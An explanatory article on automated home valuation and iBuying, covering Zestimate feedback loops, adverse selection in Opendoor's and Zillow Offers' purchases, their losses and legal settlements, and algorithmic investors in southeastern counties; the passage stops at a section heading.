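Yu also found that relying on the Zestimate might reduce racial disparities in home prices, because it is less biased than people's other information. The size of the effect depends on how discrimination is spread across homes. Suppose ten identical homes on a street would each sell for $200,000, but discrimination lowers the price of five of them by $10,000. A model trained on these sales values every home at $195,000. With a pass-through of 0.15, the owners who face discrimination get $190,750 and the others get $199,250, so the gap shrinks from $10,000 to $8,500. The average price is still $195,000, because each $750 gain comes with a $750 loss for a neighbour. If discrimination lowers the price of every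 home on the street, the model's estimates reflect the lower prices and do not raise them.

The estimates may also be less reliable in majority-Black neighbourhoods, where Zhu, Neal and Young found that automated valuation models make larger errors even with better data and machine learning. Both findings could be true, since estimates can be less biased than buyers on average but still miss individual homes by more.

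### Do the gains survive feedback?

Miller describes the Zestimate in the Pittsburgh researchers' model as an unbiased signal of a home's value. Neither his summary nor the paper's abstract mentions retraining the Zestimate on sales it influenced, and the paper's reference list contains nothing on feedback loops, so the model almost certainly treats the estimate's quality as given.

This assumption matters little for the nine months of the study, because the Zestimate had been public for 13 years by then and its errors already included the effects of any earlier feedback. It matters more for the comparison with a market that has no Zestimate. In that market, neighbours' sale prices would no longer contain the Zestimate's errors, which would make them better evidence for a seller. But those neighbours would also have known less when they sold, so their prices might be more scattered. It isn't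 clear which way this biases the comparison.

Feedback also makes the estimate less useful as a second opinion. In the poor area, where the owner's typical error was 20% and the Zestimate's was 15%, combining the two gave an error of 12% because their errors were unrelated. If owners judge their homes partly by neighbours' sales that the Zestimate has influenced, the errors become correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 and the same weights, the combined error is 14.6%. That is still much better than the owner's own 20%, but the improvement is about a third smaller than it was without feedback.

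The loss could be greatest in the neighbourhoods that gain the most. People there have less other information, and Yu's results suggest that they would rely more on the estimate. Malik and Manzoor estimated pass-through at about 50% for small, cheap homes and 10% for large, expensive ones, which fits this pattern. At those rates, an error that recurs in every round of retraining doubles for the cheap homes but grows by only 11% for the expensive ones. If estimates for a poor neighbourhood were slightly too low year after year, its sellers could therefore lose a good deal more than sellers in a rich neighbourhood would from the same error.

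In Malik and Manzoor's model, feedback can make sellers worse off than they would be without an estimate. This depends on how impatient and risk-averse they are and how well they could price their homes themselves. It requires much more reliance on the estimate than anyone has measured for typical homes, so feedback probably doesn't eliminate the average gain in Pittsburgh, though it may reduce it below 4% to 6%. The larger gain for poor neighbourhoods is less certain.

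Researchers could check this without collecting new data, because the Pittsburgh study's data files are public. They could simulate a round of sales, recalculate every Zestimate from the simulated prices, and repeat this several times. If buyer surplus and seller profit in the poor neighbourhoods fell from round to round, the gains measured in 2019 would overstate the Zestimate's long-term benefit to buyers and sellers there.

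## Opendoor and the problem of buying houses by formula

An iBuyer's estimate largely sets the price the company pays for a home. Because the owner can refuse the offer, the estimate also determines which homes the company buys.

The main study of this business is *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020). It uses property records from 2013 to 2018 for Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, near Atlanta, including more than 6,000 iBuyer transactions. Opendoor, which started in 2014, was the largest of the iBuyers studied.

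### From an estimate to a resale

The averages in the study show roughly what happens to a home that would sell for $400,000 on the open market.

1. The owner enters her address and describes the home's condition, and an AVM estimates its value.
2. The company makes a cash offer, often within hours. iBuyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers paid for similar homes, which makes the price $385,600.
3. The company inspects the home, more briefly than an ordinary buyer would, and may deduct the cost of repairs. Suppose this one needs none.
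4. The company charges a service fee of about 7%, or $27,000, so the owner receives $358,600.
5. The company makes minor repairs but seldom renovates, and the home usually stands empty.
6. The company lists the home for sale like any other seller. iBuyers got 1.6% more than other sellers of similar homes, or $406,400 here, and typically held a home for about 100 days.

The difference between the two prices, called the spread, was about 5% of the purchase price. The spread and the fee have to cover interest, property tax, upkeep and the cost of reselling.

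If the owner had sold through an agent for a 6% commission, she would have received $376,000, about $17,400 more than from the quick sale, but an average listing took 91 days to sell. Buchak and colleagues found that people who sold to iBuyers were more likely to leave the area afterwards, which suggests that many were in a hurry to move.

### Why unbiased offers lose money

Suppose a company offers exactly what its model estimates, and the estimates are right on average. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%. Every owner knows what her home is worth and accepts only an offer at or above that value.

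Half the owners accept. The company never buys the homes it undervalued, so the low offers don't offset the high ones. If the errors follow a bell curve, the positive ones average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. Because of this adverse selection, the company overpays by an average of 4%, or $16,000 on a $400,000 home, although its model has no bias.

Retraining can make things worse when the errors come from something missing from the model's data, such as traffic noise. Suppose a large group of homes has identical records and an average value of $400,000, with a standard deviation of $20,000. The company offers $400,000 for each home, and the owners of the worse half accept. If it then retrains only on the resale prices of homes it bought, its next offer will be $384,000, and the owners of the better homes in that half will refuse.

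| Round | Offer | Owners who accept | Average value of homes bought | Average loss per home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $400,000 | 50% | $384,000 | $16,000 |
| 2 | $384,000 | 21% | $372,700 | $11,300 |
| 3 | $372,700 | 9% | $363,500 | $9,200 |

The average home in the group is worth $400,000 throughout. The model correctly learns the value of the homes the company bought, but each new offer attracts a worse selection. Economists call this a lemons problem, after the American word for a bad used car.

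A company can avoid the downward spiral by training its model on everyone's sales, because its own offers don't determine which homes are in that data. That keeps the estimate at $400,000, but the company still loses $16,000 on each purchase. To avoid that loss, it also needs to learn from its own purchases how far below the estimate to bid.

Real owners are less certain what their homes are worth. This helps the company, because an owner with a poor idea of her home's value often turns down a generous offer or accepts a low one. If owners' errors have a standard deviation of 5% and are unrelated to the model's, the average overpayment falls to 2.8%, or about $11,300. If the standard deviation is 14%, it falls to 1.3%, or about $5,400.

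Owners will also take less for a quick sale. If every owner would give up 4% and the company cuts all its offers by 4%, half of the fully informed owners still accept. On average, the company then pays about what these homes are worth, because adverse selection cancels the discount. Only the fee and any gain on resale are left to cover its costs.

### How iBuyers limited their losses

The average discount of 3.6%, about $9,000 per home, seems to be mostly what sellers paid for a quick sale. Hidden defects probably don't explain most of the discount, because they would also have lowered the resale prices, and iBuyers resold at a premium without doing much renovation. Part of that premium probably came from patience, since iBuyers listed homes for 2.3% more than ordinary sellers did and were less likely to give up on a sale.

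iBuyers' prices also followed recorded features more closely than other prices did. A standard regression on those features, with an adjustment for each zip code in each quarter, explained over 80% of the variation in iBuyer prices but 68% of the variation in other sales. Buchak and colleagues took this as evidence of pricing by algorithm. The smaller number of iBuyer sales could account for some of the gap, because local adjustments fit more easily when there are few sales in each area. Without these adjustments, the figures were about 50% and 40%. iBuyers also chose homes that were easy to price, which would improve the fit whatever method they used to value them.

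To measure that choice, the researchers needed to know which homes were hard to price. They fitted a price model to sales from 2006 to 2012, before iBuyers existed, so that the companies' prices couldn't influence the results, and calculated which features went with large errors. When a home's predicted error was 10 percentage points higher, the chance that an iBuyer would buy it was 0.79 percentage points lower. This is a very large effect, since the average chance over the whole period was 0.60%. iBuyers bought none of the quarter of homes that were hardest to price, and among the homes they did buy, their returns were lowest on those that were harder to price.

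Avoiding these unusual homes protects the company, but if it never buys any, it can't use resales to check whether the model has improved at valuing them. An error rate based on its purchases would also be lower than the model's error rate for the whole market.

### Speed, information and liquidity

Buchak and colleagues then built a model of a housing market to work out what limits iBuyers. In the model, owners sometimes need to move, and half of those who do are impatient. An owner can have only one home at a time, so she must sell before she buys. She can list her home and wait for a buyer, or sell it to an iBuyer within 15 days. About 11% of homes have a defect that the seller knows about and an ordinary buyer would find. The iBuyer sees only an imperfect signal of the defect.

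The researchers chose the model's remaining values to match the 2018 data, then varied them to see how iBuyers' share of sales would change.

| Change to the model | iBuyers' share of sales |
| --- | --- |
| None | About 5% |
| A purchase takes 25 days instead of 15 | Below 1% |
| A purchase takes 90 days | About 0% |
| The iBuyer can't tell which homes have defects | Just above 1% |
| A tenant lives in each home until it sells | About 14% |
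| Ordinary listings sell in about 30 days | Close to 0% |

Nearly all the owners who sell to iBuyers are impatient, so ten extra days matter a lot. The company can't easily use that time for a better inspection, because the owners who would accept its discount won't wait.

Owners of sound homes are less likely to sell to an iBuyer when liquidity, or how quickly homes sell, is either low or very high. Where sales are slow, an empty home may develop a leak that nobody notices for weeks. The iBuyer has to lower its offers to cover such costs, so owners of sound homes list them instead. Where sales are very fast, these owners have little reason to accept any discount. In the model's fastest market, about 80% of the homes that the iBuyer bought after judging them sound had defects.

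The model implies that iBuyers should have bought fewer houses during the 2021 boom, when rising prices made buying look safe. In June 2021, typical homes found a buyer in under 30 days in about 67% of American metropolitan areas, compared with 5% a year earlier. Zillow expanded its homebuying programme instead, then closed it that November.

The model's estimates of hidden defects are surprisingly small, with a defect costing $1,490 and the iBuyer misreading 0.3% of homes. Buchak and colleagues conclude that the companies' technology was very effective within the narrow group of homes they bought, but that their margins were too thin to absorb even small errors. The estimates come from years when prices were mostly rising, so they are weak evidence of how well the technology works in a downturn. Even with perfect technology, iBuyers' share in the model never exceeds 20%.

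The *Journal of Political Economy* has since accepted the paper, according to Gregor Matvos's list of *Published and forthcoming papers*. In the rewritten abstract, Buchak and colleagues still conclude that iBuyers work best for liquid, easily valued homes, but they mention only a "positive gross spread" where the older abstract gave 5%. They also add a comparison with cars, which dealers have traded for much longer. Cars are more alike than homes and easier to price, and dealers can move them to where the buyers are.

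In an essay on this work for Columbia Business School, Tomasz Piskorski, another of the four researchers, puts the average discount at 3%, somewhat below the earlier 3.6%. He writes that a valuation error of just above 5% can be enough to make iBuyers' market share collapse. The simple example above shows why, since a standard deviation of 5% with fully informed owners costs the company 4% per home, more than the entire discount.

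### The 2022 downturn

Errors in valuing individual homes partly average out over thousands of purchases, but a fall in the whole market affects every home a company owns. Opendoor bought about 35,000 homes in 2022, almost as many as the year before. Mortgage rates more than doubled that year, and the company had to resell in the autumn homes it had bought at spring prices. It lost $928 million in the third quarter, including a write-down of $573 million on homes it still owned, and about $1.4 billion over the year.

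Opendoor responded by lowering its offers relative to its estimates, which widened its spread, and by buying only about 11,000 homes in 2023. A wider spread protects a company against falling prices, but it also drives away owners who have other options. By the mechanism in the Buchak model, the homes still offered to the company are worse on average, so it gains less than the amount by which it cut its offers.

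### What Opendoor told sellers and shareholders

In August 2022, Opendoor agreed to pay $62 million to settle a case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Opendoor's advertising had compared what owners would receive from the company and on the open market, and nearly always showed them receiving more from Opendoor. The FTC alleged that most sellers lost thousands of dollars by selling to the company. It also alleged that Opendoor claimed to offer market value and make its money from its fee, while it was making offers below market value and profiting from the resale.

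Opendoor said that it strongly disagreed with the allegations and that the case concerned marketing from 2017 to 2019, which it had since changed. Because the case was settled, no court tested the allegations. But the findings of Buchak and colleagues support the central one, because the average seller in their data accepted a lower price and paid a slightly higher fee. Many of these sellers may well have found a quick sale worth the money, but they needed to know how much they were giving up.

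Misleading sellers in this way would also have reduced the company's adverse selection problem. An owner who believes an offer equals market value is less likely to refuse it when it is too low, so the company buys some of the homes it has undervalued. The settlement requires Opendoor to have reliable evidence for claims about sellers' costs and savings. In 2024 the FTC sent the money to nearly 55,000 people, an average of about $1,100 each, compared with an average discount of about $9,000.

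Opendoor had told investors that its algorithm could adjust its prices to changing conditions. Shareholders sued in October 2022, alleging that the algorithm couldn't do so accurately when the market turned. By then the research firm YipitData had estimated that Opendoor lost money on 42% of the homes it resold that August. Opendoor agreed in 2025 to settle for $39 million, without admitting wrongdoing.

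The losses alone don't show whether the statements were false. Even a good algorithm can't change the price the company has already paid for a home, and nobody can reliably predict a turn in mortgage rates. But a low error rate during the preceding boom would have been poor evidence that the algorithm could work in a downturn.

### Buying more at a smaller spread

By 2025, the cautious approach had left Opendoor buying few homes. It bought 1,169 in the third quarter, down from 3,504 a year earlier, according to the results reposted in Earnings Whispers' *Earnings Release*. Kaz Nejatian, the new chief executive, announced in Opendoor's *Q3 2025 Open House* (2025) that he was "refounding" it as a software and AI company. He told investors that buying fewer homes to get a large spread was a bad strategy, RISMedia reported. He planned to "buy and sell lots and lots of homes quickly".

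The table combines the figures from Opendoor's *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026) with the latest quarter's figures from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Q3 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Homes bought | Homes sold | Value of unsold homes | For sale over 120 days | Gross margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q2 2025 | 1,757 | 4,299 | $1.53 billion | 36% | 8.2% |
| Q3 2025 | 1,169 | 2,568 | $1.05 billion | 51% | 7.2% |
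| Q4 2025 | 1,706 | 1,978 | $0.93 billion | 33% | 7.7% |
| Q1 2026 | 2,474 | 1,921 | $1.14 billion | 10% | 10.0% |
| Q2 2026 | 4,378 | 2,339 | $1.85 billion | 9% | 9.7% |
| Q3 2026 | 4,865 | 2,728 | $2.57 billion | 18% | 3.7% |

The strategy seemed to work until the summer. Opendoor's *Q4 2025 Open House* reported that homes bought in October 2025 were selling more than twice as fast as those bought a year earlier, and that over half had sold or were under contract. The *Q1 2026 Open House* reported that 10% of the company's homes had been for sale for more than 120 days, compared with 33% for the whole market. In August 2026, Opendoor said that its path to profit did not depend on a recovery in housing.

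Some of these figures would have improved even if the pricing hadn't. A home bought in May can't have been for sale for 120 days by the end of June, so a company that rapidly increases its purchases lowers its share of long-unsold homes. Slow buying had made the figure look worse in 2025, as the homes Opendoor still held spent longer on the market. Early results for each month's purchases are also likely to look better than the final ones, because the homes that sell first are often the ones the company valued correctly, while overpriced homes tend to sell later, after price cuts.

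In the third quarter of 2026, the share of long-unsold homes doubled to 18%, even though Opendoor had bought more homes than in the previous quarter. Revenue rose 11.7% from a year earlier, short of the company's forecast of at least 20%. Without a $53 million write-down of its unsold homes, the gross margin would have been about 8.9%. The net loss of $218 million included $96 million of stock-based pay. 24/7 Wall St. reports that Opendoor now admits it is behind on its goal of an adjusted profit by the end of the year, and blames a slower housing market.

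That explanation is plausible. Mortgage rates rose quickly late in the quarter, and *What Offerpad Solutions (OPAD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Johansen, 2026) reports that Offerpad, a smaller iBuyer, also missed its revenue forecast. But Offerpad reduced its purchases, while Opendoor's were nearly 1.8 times its sales. Adverse selection could have contributed too, since owners who expect prices to fall have more reason to accept an offer based on past sales.

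Opendoor's published totals aren't enough to separate the effects of selection and the market. A fair test would compare each home's resale price with those of similar homes that Opendoor didn't buy, in the same area and month. Selection would be the likely cause if Opendoor's homes did worse, and the market if they did equally well.

Opendoor is also expanding a product called Cash Now, More Later, which pays the owner part of the money upfront and more after the resale. An owner who knows her home has a hidden defect gains less from this offer, because the defect will lower her second payment. The company risks less money on each home, but the owner bears part of the loss if the model overestimated the home's value or the market falls before it sells.

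## Zillow Offers and the failure to forecast resale prices

Opendoor's worst losses came in 2022, when mortgage rates doubled. Zillow had left the same business a year earlier, while American house prices were still rising. The company's accounts and the records of a shareholder lawsuit suggest that it failed mostly for reasons other than its model's influence on prices, even though it was buying homes with the help of its own published estimates.

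### From launch to wind-down

Zillow began buying homes in April 2018 under the name Zillow Offers. On the company's November 2, 2021 earnings call, chief executive Rich Barton said it had originally wanted to be "a market maker" that earned a small, steady return by buying and reselling homes, without betting on where prices would go (Zillow Group, 2021). It aimed to keep its average return per home within 2% (200 basis points) of breaking even, which is a gain or loss of up to $8,000 on a $400,000 home.

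In February 2021, Zillow began presenting the Zestimate as an initial cash offer for eligible homes in more than 20 metropolitan areas. Zillow could still change the price after checking the home's condition. An analyst on the November call described the long-term aim as turning the Zestimate into "a live bid".

According to Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021), the first quarter of 2021 was the most profitable in Zillow's history, with net income of $52 million. Zillow then bought homes much faster. In the third quarter, it bought 9,680 and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Its unsold homes were valued at $3.76 billion at the end of September, up from $0.49 billion nine months earlier, according to accounts filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (Zillow Group, *Exhibit 99.2*, 2021). Over the same period, its borrowing under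 credit facilities rose by $2 billion.

Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* reports that Zillow stopped signing contracts for more homes in October and blamed a backlog in renovations and closings. Two weeks later it closed the programme and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its more than 6,400 jobs. Its share price fell 32% in two days.

### Today's value and the resale price

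A Zestimate is an estimate of what a home would sell for now. Zillow Offers also needed to know what the home would sell for three to six months later, after the purchase, the repairs and the search for a buyer. If V is today's value, g the monthly growth in prices and h the number of months until the resale, the expected resale price is

V × (1 + g)ʰ.

A company can estimate a home's current value, V, exactly and still lose money because it is wrong about the rate of price growth, g. Suppose it correctly values a home at $400,000, expects prices to rise by 1.5% a month, and plans to resell after four months. It expects to get about $424,500. If prices rise by only 0.5% a month, it gets about $408,100. That is about $16,000 less than planned, twice what Zillow's target allowed, even though prices never fell.

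As Opendoor's losses in 2022 showed, buying more homes doesn't reduce this kind of error. If σᵢ is the typical error in valuing a single home, σₘ the typical error in forecasting the whole market and N the number of homes, the typical error in the company's average return is

√(σₘ² + σᵢ²/N).

A σᵢ of 10% corresponds to a median error of about 7%, close to Zillow's figure for off-market homes. Averaged over 3,000 homes, these individual errors shrink to 0.18%, but a market forecast that misses by 4% leaves an average error of 4% however many homes the company buys.

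Investors could learn little about the risk from the Zestimate's accuracy, because its error rates test V and not g. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2021, gave median errors of 2.65% for listed homes and 7.26% for off-market homes, and said that the year's upgrades had improved the model. All of that could be true even though the company lost hundreds of millions of dollars on homes that year.

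Zillow didn't publish its forecast errors by quarter. The nearest substitute is its average return on homes sold, which also depends on the costs of repairing, holding and selling them. Barton told analysts that this return had gone from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. On a $400,000 home, that is a gain of about $23,000 followed by an expected loss of $20,000 to $28,000.

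Barton also said that Zillow could probably have solved its forecasting problems in most markets. But he thought the business would have to become 10 or 20 times larger to make money consistently, which would have put too much capital at risk. At 20 times the size, Zillow would have held about $75 billion of homes. A 6% loss on those would have cost $4.5 billion, more than the $3.2 billion the whole company had in cash and investments.

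### One quarter, several losses

Michigan Public reported that Zillow Offers lost about $304 million in the third quarter, while *Zillow Flames Out of iBuying, Cites 'Unpredictability'* (Williams, 2021) put the loss at $381 million. Both figures come from the results Zillow Group (2021) announced on the day of the closure, but they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
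| $304 million | Write-down of homes that Zillow owned at the end of September |
| $328 million | Net loss of the whole company, after profits from its other businesses |
| $381 million | Loss of the Homes segment before interest, depreciation and stock-based pay |
| $422 million | Loss of the Homes segment before tax, including those costs |
| $240–265 million | Further losses expected in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes Zillow had already agreed to buy |

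Each of the next three figures includes the $304 million, so adding it to any of them would count it twice. The last row is a separate loss. The most complete figure for the cost of buying and selling homes that quarter is $422 million. Zillow also expected to spend $175 million to $230 million on closing the programme, including severance pay and cancelled leases.

The write-down was about 7.5% of what the unsold homes had cost. Zillow calculated it by comparing each home's cost, including repairs, with the expected resale price minus the cost of selling, so the figure doesn't mean that Zillow had paid 7.5% more than the homes were worth. Suppose Zillow paid $400,000 for a home, spent $10,000 on repairs, and expected to sell it for $410,000 with selling costs of $20,000. It would write the home down by $20,000 even though it expected to sell it for more than it had paid.

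### A sudden change in price growth

Zillow said that prices had moved in ways it hadn't thought possible. Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, said that in the first half of 2021 its forecasts hadn't kept up with the rise in prices. Zillow therefore offered too little and made unusually large profits. After the strong first quarter, it decided to buy more homes. In the second half, prices kept rising, but much more slowly, and Zillow had paid more for many homes than it could expect to get back.

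A model that learns from the recent past forecasts too little price growth when growth speeds up and too much when it slows. For example, if the model expects each quarter's growth to match the previous quarter's, its forecast is two percentage points too low when growth rises from 3% to 5%, and three points too high when growth then falls to 2%. The company earns more than it planned in the first case and less in the second, without any change in how it values homes.

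The slowdown probably explains some of the loss, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. If Zillow priced its offers to break even and held homes for four months, a loss of 6% means prices rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month less than it expected. Prices were still rising, as an analyst pointed out on the call. If they rose by 1% a month, Zillow must have expected 2.5%, which is about 34% a year. A model extrapolating from the hottest cities that spring might have forecast that much, but it seems too high for the whole country.

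Other iBuyers faced the same slowdown. According to a university's summary of Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report*, the median markup between iBuyers' purchase and resale prices fell from 6.7% to 1.8% in one quarter, and in several metropolitan areas the typical home sold at a loss. These figures include Zillow's own sales. Opendoor got through the slowdown, so something about Zillow's buying must have made it more vulnerable.

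There is also some evidence that Zillow overpaid more in some cities than in others. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) describes a Bank of America study of more than 300 homes that Zillow had bought and was trying to sell. The study found very large overpayments in some cities, which left the company exposed to even a mild cooling of the market. Because overpriced homes take longer to sell, a sample of homes still for sale can't show how much Zillow overpaid on average.

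### The owners who accepted

Zillow certainly faced adverse selection. Barton said that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow, and those who did were presumably more likely to have received a generous one. But Zillow had faced the same problem in the second quarter, when it made a large profit, so adverse selection can explain the swing only if it suddenly got worse.

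Owners who noticed the slowdown had more reason to accept an offer based on the spring's sales, and may have done so more often. Zillow's accounts, like Opendoor's, don't show whether this happened.

### Project Ketchup

Shareholders who sued Zillow gave another explanation. Their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) alleges that the company raised its offers above what its algorithm recommended to buy more homes. By early 2021 Zillow had fallen behind other iBuyers, and it had told investors it intended to reach 5,000 purchases a month. (The 9,680 homes it bought in the third quarter come to about 3,200 a month.) The complaint alleges that Zillow started a programme called Project Ketchup to catch up, that staff added "overlays", or extra amounts, to the algorithm's prices, and that employees repeatedly warned that the company was paying too much.

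midpage's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2022), a summary of an early ruling in the case, puts the alleged overlays at 400 to 800 basis points. On a $400,000 home, that is $16,000 to $32,000. The expected fourth-quarter loss of 500 to 700 basis points falls within the same range, so overlays of this size could have caused most of it, if Zillow applied them to most of the homes.

No court has found that this happened. In 2022, Judge Thomas Zilly largely refused to dismiss the case, but at that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would break the law. The *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) also describes Project Ketchup, but cites the complaint for its description. The order allowed shareholders to sue as a group. An appeals court upheld it in September 2025, and on October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear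 Zillow's appeal. The petition from Zillow Group (2026) was about the requirements for such group lawsuits, not how the company had priced homes.

Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date in September 2027, but there will probably be no trial. Zillow agreed on October 28, 2026, to pay $212.5 million to settle, Stempel (2026) reported for Reuters in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*. Zillow admitted no wrongdoing, and insurance will cover about $48 million. A judge must still approve the settlement. Hagens Berman (2026), the law firm representing the shareholders, said the settlement covers people who bought Zillow shares between August 5 and November 2, 2021.

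The payment is more than five times what Opendoor agreed to pay its shareholders, but it doesn't measure how much Zillow overpaid for homes. The lawsuit was about whether Zillow had misled investors, and the size of a settlement depends on how far the shares fell and how each side rates its chances at trial.

The allegation and Zillow's own account may be compatible. Parker said the forecasts were too low in the first half of the year. If the algorithm's prices were 4% too low in the spring, a 6% overlay would have made the average offer about 2% too high. Once growth slowed and the algorithm caught up, the same overlay would have made offers 6% too high. A manager could have added the overlay as a sensible correction and left it in place too long. This is a guess, and the complaint describes a less innocent motive.

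Overlays would also have changed which owners accepted. In the earlier example, every owner knows her home's value and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 5%. If the company offers 6.4% less than the model's estimates, 10% of owners accept and it overpays by an average of 2.4%. If it raises all its offers by six points, 47% of owners accept and it overpays by an average of 3.8%. The average overpayment rises by much less than six points because the higher offers also attract owners whose homes the model had valued correctly or too low. The total loss still rises more than sevenfold, because the company buys nearly five times as many homes.

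A record of the algorithm's price, the actual offer and the resale price for each home would show how much of the loss came from the overlays. Zillow must have most of these figures, but without a trial they may never become public.

### Slow renovations and resales

Zillow couldn't repair and sell homes as fast as it bought them. Its Homes segment had revenue of $1.2 billion in the third quarter, against a forecast of about $1.45 billion, and the company attributed the gap mainly to a lack of capacity to renovate and resell homes. It said labour shortages across the industry had made this worse. The shareholders alleged that Zillow had also caused the problem itself by cutting what it paid contractors, who then refused jobs.

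The direct cost of the delays seems to have been small. The segment's interest expense for the quarter was $15.7 million, less than 4% of its loss before tax. Property tax and upkeep would add to that, but not nearly enough to explain a write-down of $304 million. While prices are rising, a home that sells a month late should sell for slightly more.

Delay mattered more because it made the forecasts harder. A home that takes six months to resell instead of three requires a forecast twice as far ahead, and homes bought in summer may reach the market in late autumn, when there are fewer buyers. The backlog also left Zillow with thousands of homes to sell at once when it decided to leave the business. Builder reported that Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 of them for $2.8 billion. Zillow couldn't wait for the best offers, so part of the expected loss may reflect its rush to sell.

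The evidence favours the explanation that price growth slowed and Zillow's offers were too high for the slower growth, on far more homes than it could handle. The published evidence doesn't show how much of the overpayment came from the forecasts and how much from managers' decisions.

### Did Zillow's purchases raise its own estimates?

In a feedback failure, Zillow would have overpaid for some homes, its model would have treated those sales as evidence of higher values, and the higher estimates would have led it to overpay for the next ones. Whether this could have happened on a large scale depends mostly on how many of the sales the model used were Zillow's own purchases.

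iBuyers bought 27,244 homes in the third quarter of 2021, or 1.9% of all homes sold. Zillow's 9,680 were about 36% of those, which makes its national share about 0.7%. The same summary names Phoenix, Atlanta, Dallas–Fort Worth, Houston and Charlotte as the places where owners sold the most homes to iBuyers, so its share was probably higher there, but the summary doesn't give Zillow's share in each city.

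A simple calculation gives an idea of the share it would have needed. Let s be the share of comparable sales in which Zillow was the buyer, o the percentage it paid above its own estimate, a the pass-through from the estimate to other people's sale prices, and e the estimate's error. Zillow then overpays by e + o and other buyers by a × e. If retraining sets the new estimate to the average price, its error is

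s(e + o) + (1 − s)ae,

and after many rounds it settles at

e = s × o / ((1 − s)(1 − a)).

The table uses an overpayment of 6%, the middle of the range the shareholders alleged, and a pass-through of 0.15.

| Zillow's share of comparable sales | Increase in the estimates | On a $400,000 home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7% (its national share) | 0.05% | $200 |
| 5.3% (a city where iBuyers buy 15% of homes) | 0.4% | $1,600 |
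| 12.4% | 1% | $4,000 |
| 46% | 6% | $24,000 |

The second row is meant as a generous estimate of feedback, with iBuyers' share in the city set at about eight times the national figure and Zillow making its usual 36% of their purchases. Even then, feedback would have added $1,600 to an estimate, compared with an expected loss of $20,000 to $28,000 on a home of that price. With a pass-through of 0.5, Zillow would still have needed to account for 7.7% of all comparable sales to raise its estimates by 1%.

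These figures also describe the process after it has settled, but Zillow bought at its fastest pace for only a few months. And each home appears in the sales records twice, once when Zillow bought it and once when Zillow resold it. When the resale price was lower, it also became a comparable sale, which would have pulled the estimates back down.

Feedback could have been stronger in a few neighbourhoods, because the standard homes that iBuyers prefer tend to be close together. If Zillow bought three of the last 20 similar homes sold on a housing estate (15%), its estimates there could end up about 1.2%, or $5,000, too high. That would matter to the neighbours, but it couldn't have produced losses across dozens of markets.

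Showing the Zestimate as an offer may also have affected the prices of homes Zillow didn't buy. An owner who can sell to Zillow for $400,000 is unlikely to take $390,000 from anyone else, so the offer could have worked as a minimum price even for the 90% or so of owners who turned it down. This would have raised the pass-through more for homes that Zillow had overvalued relative to the owner's other offers than for homes it had undervalued, because a minimum below those other offers wouldn't raise the sale price. Nobody seems to have measured the effect, and Zillow's right to change its price after an inspection would have weakened it.

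Zillow's losses are evidence against a strong feedback loop. If its estimates had raised prices across the market, other buyers would have paid the higher prices too, and Zillow could have resold its homes for roughly what it expected. Instead, it found within months that most buyers didn't think the homes were worth that much.

Zillow forecast the market poorly and, if the shareholders' allegations are true, its managers raised offers above even that forecast. The evidence doesn't support calling Zillow Offers a feedback failure, though there was a more ordinary loop inside the company. Forecasts that were too low produced large profits early in 2021, and Zillow responded by buying more homes just before its forecasts became too high.

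## How algorithmic investors changed the prices of other homes

Zillow's purchases were too small a share of sales to raise its own estimates much. But a company that values homes by algorithm can also raise prices by bidding on homes it doesn't buy, and those bids don't appear in sales records. Raymond (2025), in *The Market Effects of Algorithms*, measured how prices changed when such companies entered the housing market in Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Tennessee. The largest of these companies bought houses to rent out.

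### County records as an experiment

Investors look for places where prices are about to rise, so a price rise after they arrive doesn't show that they caused it. The ideal experiment would allow valuation algorithms in some counties, chosen at random, and ban them in others. Raymond used changes in public records as a substitute. An algorithm needs past sales and property features in digital form, and county governments collect both. From the early 2000s, these counties moved their records from paper to online databases at different times, depending on when each had the legal authority, the software and the time to scan thousands of documents.

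Raymond determined when 400 counties digitised their records by interviewing officials and checking archived copies of county websites. Counties that digitised early were similar to those that digitised late. Even population, one of the strongest predictors of timing, made only a modest difference. Records from other counties were a poor substitute for a county's own. In a simulation, price models trained on one county's sales were off by about 10% of the sale price in that county and by 39% in another.

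Raymond then sorted the companies that bought houses into two groups, using public filings, news coverage, websites, interviews and LinkedIn profiles. A company counted as an algorithmic investor if it said it used automated valuation or acquisition software, or if it employed data scientists to help choose purchases. The rest counted as human investors. The 35 algorithmic investors made about 122,000 of the 6.7 million purchases between 2009 and 2021. One of them, Amherst Residential, said its software assessed about 500 new listings a day and gave its staff a ranked list each morning.

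Some companies may have exaggerated their technology, and others may not have disclosed it. As a check, Raymond compared where investors bought homes. Algorithmic investors made 3% of their purchases in the zip code of their headquarters, compared with 35% for human investors, who depend more on local knowledge. This check is only partly reassuring, because a large national landlord would buy far from its headquarters with or without an algorithm. The algorithmic investors also brought a lot of money, which could have raised prices by itself.

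Algorithmic investors' share of all sales rose from almost nothing to about 1% in the year a county digitised, and to about 2% within three years. That was roughly a fifth of all purchases by investors.

A new factory might lead a county to modernise its records and also attract investors. Raymond could test for this because counties scanned their records in batches, so some homes' records were online while those of similar homes nearby were still on paper. A factory would make both groups more attractive, but algorithmic investors' share of purchases rose by 1.2 percentage points among digitised homes and didn't detectably change among the others. This is strong evidence that the data attracted algorithmic investors.

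### What happened to prices

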